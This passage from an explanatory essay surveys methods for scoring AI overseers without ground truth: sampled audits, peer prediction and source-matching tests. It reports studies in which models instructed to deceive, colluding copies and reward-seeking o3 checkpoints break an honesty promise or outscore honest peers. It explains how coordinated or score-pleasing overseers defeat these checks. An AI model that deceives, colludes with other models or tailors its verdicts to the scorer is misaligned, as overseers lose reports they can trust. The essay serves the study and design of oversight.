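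The controller used program tests to check which answers were right. For work without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a trusted judge every flagged answer and a random sample of the unflagged ones. The sample is drawn after the auditor gives its verdict, and both models lose reward if the judge finds an error in an unflagged answer, so an auditor can no longer avoid all losses by staying silent. If the judge reviews 5% of the unflagged answers, the principal has to count each reviewed one as 20 when estimating overall quality, so a few unusual cases can distort the estimate.

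### Scoring reports against each other

Peer prediction can be used when no trusted judge can settle even a sample of the cases. It needs no ground truth because it rewards a report by how much it helps to predict other reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models. Several participants answer the same question, and a separate model, the expert, tries to predict one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The participants can be the systems under review or several overseers reporting on the same case.

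If A is the participant earning the score and B the one whose answer the expert predicts, A's score is

log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer),

where P is the probability the expert assigns. Suppose the expert gives B's answer a 20% chance at first and a 60% chance after reading A's. With natural logarithms, A scores log(0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.10. If A writes something too vague to change the prediction, the score is 0. If A's answer misleads the expert into lowering the probability to 10%, the score is about −0.69. The method repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert. An expert can earn a score too, based on the logarithm of the probabilities it gave to B's actual answer. This is the logarithmic scoring rule, which is also proper.

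The method can reward someone who knows more than everyone else. A person who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a well-explained correct answer can help an expert predict someone else's mistaken answer.

Qiu and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that applies when all participants and experts begin with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of private answers is. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, meaning that participants can't raise their expected score by lying while everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

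Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic and prove a second theorem that relaxes it. If participants and experts come from the same varied population, and both groups are large enough, nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by departing from honesty. The theorem gives a sufficient size for each group:

16(I + L) / ε × log((I + L) / ε + k / δ).

I limits how strongly one answer can bear on another, L limits how much people's beliefs differ, k is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I and L both 1, four possible answers, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 5%, the formula gives about 1,500 members per group. That size is sufficient, but smaller groups may also work. Qiu and colleagues mostly used a handful of participants and one expert, so only the experiments can support the method at that scale.

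One experiment compared honest copies of a model with copies instructed to deceive. The participants had between 2 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. Peer prediction separated honest from deceptive answers better as the size gap between participants and expert widened, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger. Ordinary AI grading, in which the small model rates each answer, did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the grader's size.

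Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone gains little from a witness, but one who can't has to rely on the witness. An honest witness then helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage, so the difference between their scores grows.

The method also worked as a training reward. After training an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, Qiu and colleagues trained it again to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy with the 135-million-parameter model as the expert, and did better than using a 7-billion-parameter grader.

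But a principal should be careful about upgrading the expert. In another test, Qiu and colleagues measured how closely each method's scores tracked whether answers were correct, using participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or grader | Correlation, peer prediction | Correlation, ordinary AI grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
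| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These correlations are low partly because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but the change of sign matters because it means that with the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The juror comparison explains why a strong expert might learn little from the participants, but not why the correlation would be negative.

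How well peer prediction scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The correlation was strongest in mathematics, where oversight needs the method least because answers can often be checked. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers. Peer prediction can therefore make a small set of known answers go further, but a principal with none can't tell whether higher scores mean higher accuracy.

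### Asking whether two answers share a source

Qiu and colleagues' version of peer prediction requires the probabilities that the expert assigns to whole passages of text, which many commercial models don't reveal. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, offer a method that needs only ordinary replies. They ask a model whether two responses are about the same source, such as the same document or paper, rather than which response is better.

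The principal makes the test by mixing real pairs, in which both responses are about the same source, with shuffled pairs, in which they aren't. The score is

share of real pairs recognised + share of shuffled pairs recognised − 1.

If the overseer correctly identifies 80% of the real pairs and 70% of the shuffled ones, its score is 0.5. This is the same quantity as Youden's J for a debate judge. An overseer that always answers "same source" scores 0. The principal can detect this because it did the shuffling and so knows the right answers, even though it doesn't know the answer to the question that this test replaces.

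This method resists manipulation because of a result called the data processing inequality. Rewriting a response without adding new information can't increase the information it shares with another response, and usually reduces it. A participant who distorts or omits what they know should therefore get a lower score on average.

Robertson and Koyejo chose this measure because it stays reliable with limited data. The best-known measure of shared information, Shannon's, has no upper limit. They prove that, in the worst case, an overseer needs about 1.4 times as many samples to certify each extra bit, and so 32 times as many to certify ten extra bits. Their measure can't go above 1, and the same theorem does not rule out certifying nearly all of it with a modest sample.

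They tested the method in ten domains by comparing pairs of faithful responses with pairs in which one response was problematic. Information-based scores ranked the faithful pair higher 64% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then rewrote the responses to be more uniform without changing their meaning. The method still succeeded 70% to 77% of the time, while AI graders that judged quality directly succeeded 54% to 67% of the time. A success rate near 75% is useful for comparing many responses from two sources, but too low to decide a single important case.

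The inequality applies only to participants who rework what they already know. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the protection can fail if participants add useless material that their responses share. For example, two reviewers who both copy a document's title and section headings make their reports easy to match without assessing anything.

### When everyone agrees on a false answer

Participants who coordinate can defeat these methods more thoroughly. The honesty theorem only establishes that no equilibrium rewards overseers more than honesty does, so a dishonest one can reward them equally. If every overseer on a panel swapped "safe" and "unsafe" in their reports, each report would predict the others as well as before, and an expert who expected the swap would award the same scores. Even a few cases with known answers would reveal the swap, provided the overseers couldn't recognise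 those cases.

Qiu and colleagues tested a simpler form of coordination with four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model and an expert of 7 billion parameters. When one copy was deceptive, it scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher. Peer prediction worked better with an expert of only 360 million parameters, giving unclear results only when three of the four copies were deceptive. They also mixed honest and deceptive models from three families in equal numbers, and peer prediction still worked better with weaker experts. So peer prediction doesn't merely reward participants for resembling the majority, but a principal shouldn't rely on it when most participants may have the same reason to lie.

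Shared errors can do the same damage without any dishonesty. Suppose three overseers wrongly believe that a certain kind of work is sound, and the expert gives each an 80% chance of saying so. If a fourth overseer agrees with them, the expert might raise that chance to 90%, and the fourth would score 0.12 for each colleague. If the fourth correctly reports a fault, the expert might lower the chance from 80% to 50%, and the fourth would score −0.47 for each. A careful explanation of why the others will miss the fault could reverse this, but only if the expert can follow it.

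Robertson and Koyejo's method has a similar weakness, because two reports can be easy to match to the same source even when both miss the same fault. Choosing overseers with different training helps here too, but Li and Cai's result about errors that all overseers share still applies.

### Overseers that learn to please the scorer

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to report well without necessarily changing what they care about, whereas training an AI overseer on its accuracy scores changes the overseer itself, which could be better or worse for the principal.

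Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, model a principal who can train an agent in only some situations. The training also shifts the agent's bias, which determines what it does elsewhere. This shift is usually incomplete, so the best training over-corrects. For a grader that marks everything one point too high, this would mean rewarding marks slightly below the correct ones on the checked cases. A proper scoring rule would never do that, because it gives the highest expected reward for a truthful report. To over-correct, though, the principal must know what forms the bias could take. If the principal wants protection against every possible form, Gao and Wolitzky find that the best approach is to ignore effects on untrained cases and train the agent to act correctly in the trained ones. On still more pessimistic assumptions, it may be best not to train the agent at all.

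A model might also learn to pursue the score more than accuracy. Reward-seeking is the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that pursues accuracy behave identically whenever the grader rewards accuracy. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. They did not state the preferences in the prompt because a model might recognise that as a test.

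They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the models also followed the grader's preference more as training went on. A different model that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 without that training.

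None of these models was an overseer, so applying the result to AI graders and auditors is an inference. The effect may also depend on the model or the training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a course project that repeated the method on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect.

There is still a general reason to expect it, since training also strengthens habits that merely accompany high reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such side effects with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. As a simplified example, suppose half of a trainee grader's attempts involve working out what the scorer wants. These attempts earn 0.8 on average, and the others earn 0.6. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, the share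 that involve this reasoning rises to 57% after one round and 95% after ten, even though the scoring formula doesn't include it.

More varied training may strengthen the effect. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is rare at the start, because working out what the scorer wants can earn reward on every kind of task, while a narrow trick works on only one. A scoring rule encourages accuracy only on the kinds of case the principal checks, but checking many kinds may teach the overseer to focus on the scorer.

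Researchers are only beginning to measure how strong these pressures are. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common. If it works on overseers, a developer could find the part of the training that rewards pleasing the scorer and change it, instead of training against each bad verdict separately. Højmark and colleagues explain that separate corrections may fail because they might teach the model only that this grader dislikes a certain behaviour in a certain setting.

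A reward-seeking overseer can still be useful. It behaves much like the self-interested agent for whom economists designed scoring rules, and it should report accurately as long as the scorer knows the truth and any case might be checked. It may report inaccurately when the scorer is wrong or when it can tell that nobody will check. If human ratings supply the score, for instance, a reward-seeking grader will pass a fault that human raters usually miss, even if it has noticed the fault.

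A principal could test for this by collecting cases in which the usual scorer was wrong and a later investigation established the truth. A grader that finds similar faults elsewhere but repeats the scorer's mistakes on these cases is probably predicting the scorer. The cases should look like ordinary work, since a reward-seeking grader that recognises the test has an incentive to give the right answers. Højmark and colleagues' method could also be adapted to graders. A developer would train one copy of a grader to believe that its scorer favours lenient verdicts and another to believe that it favours strict ones, then have both grade the same work. The more their verdicts differ, the weaker a good accuracy record is as evidence of how the grader will behave once the scoring stops.
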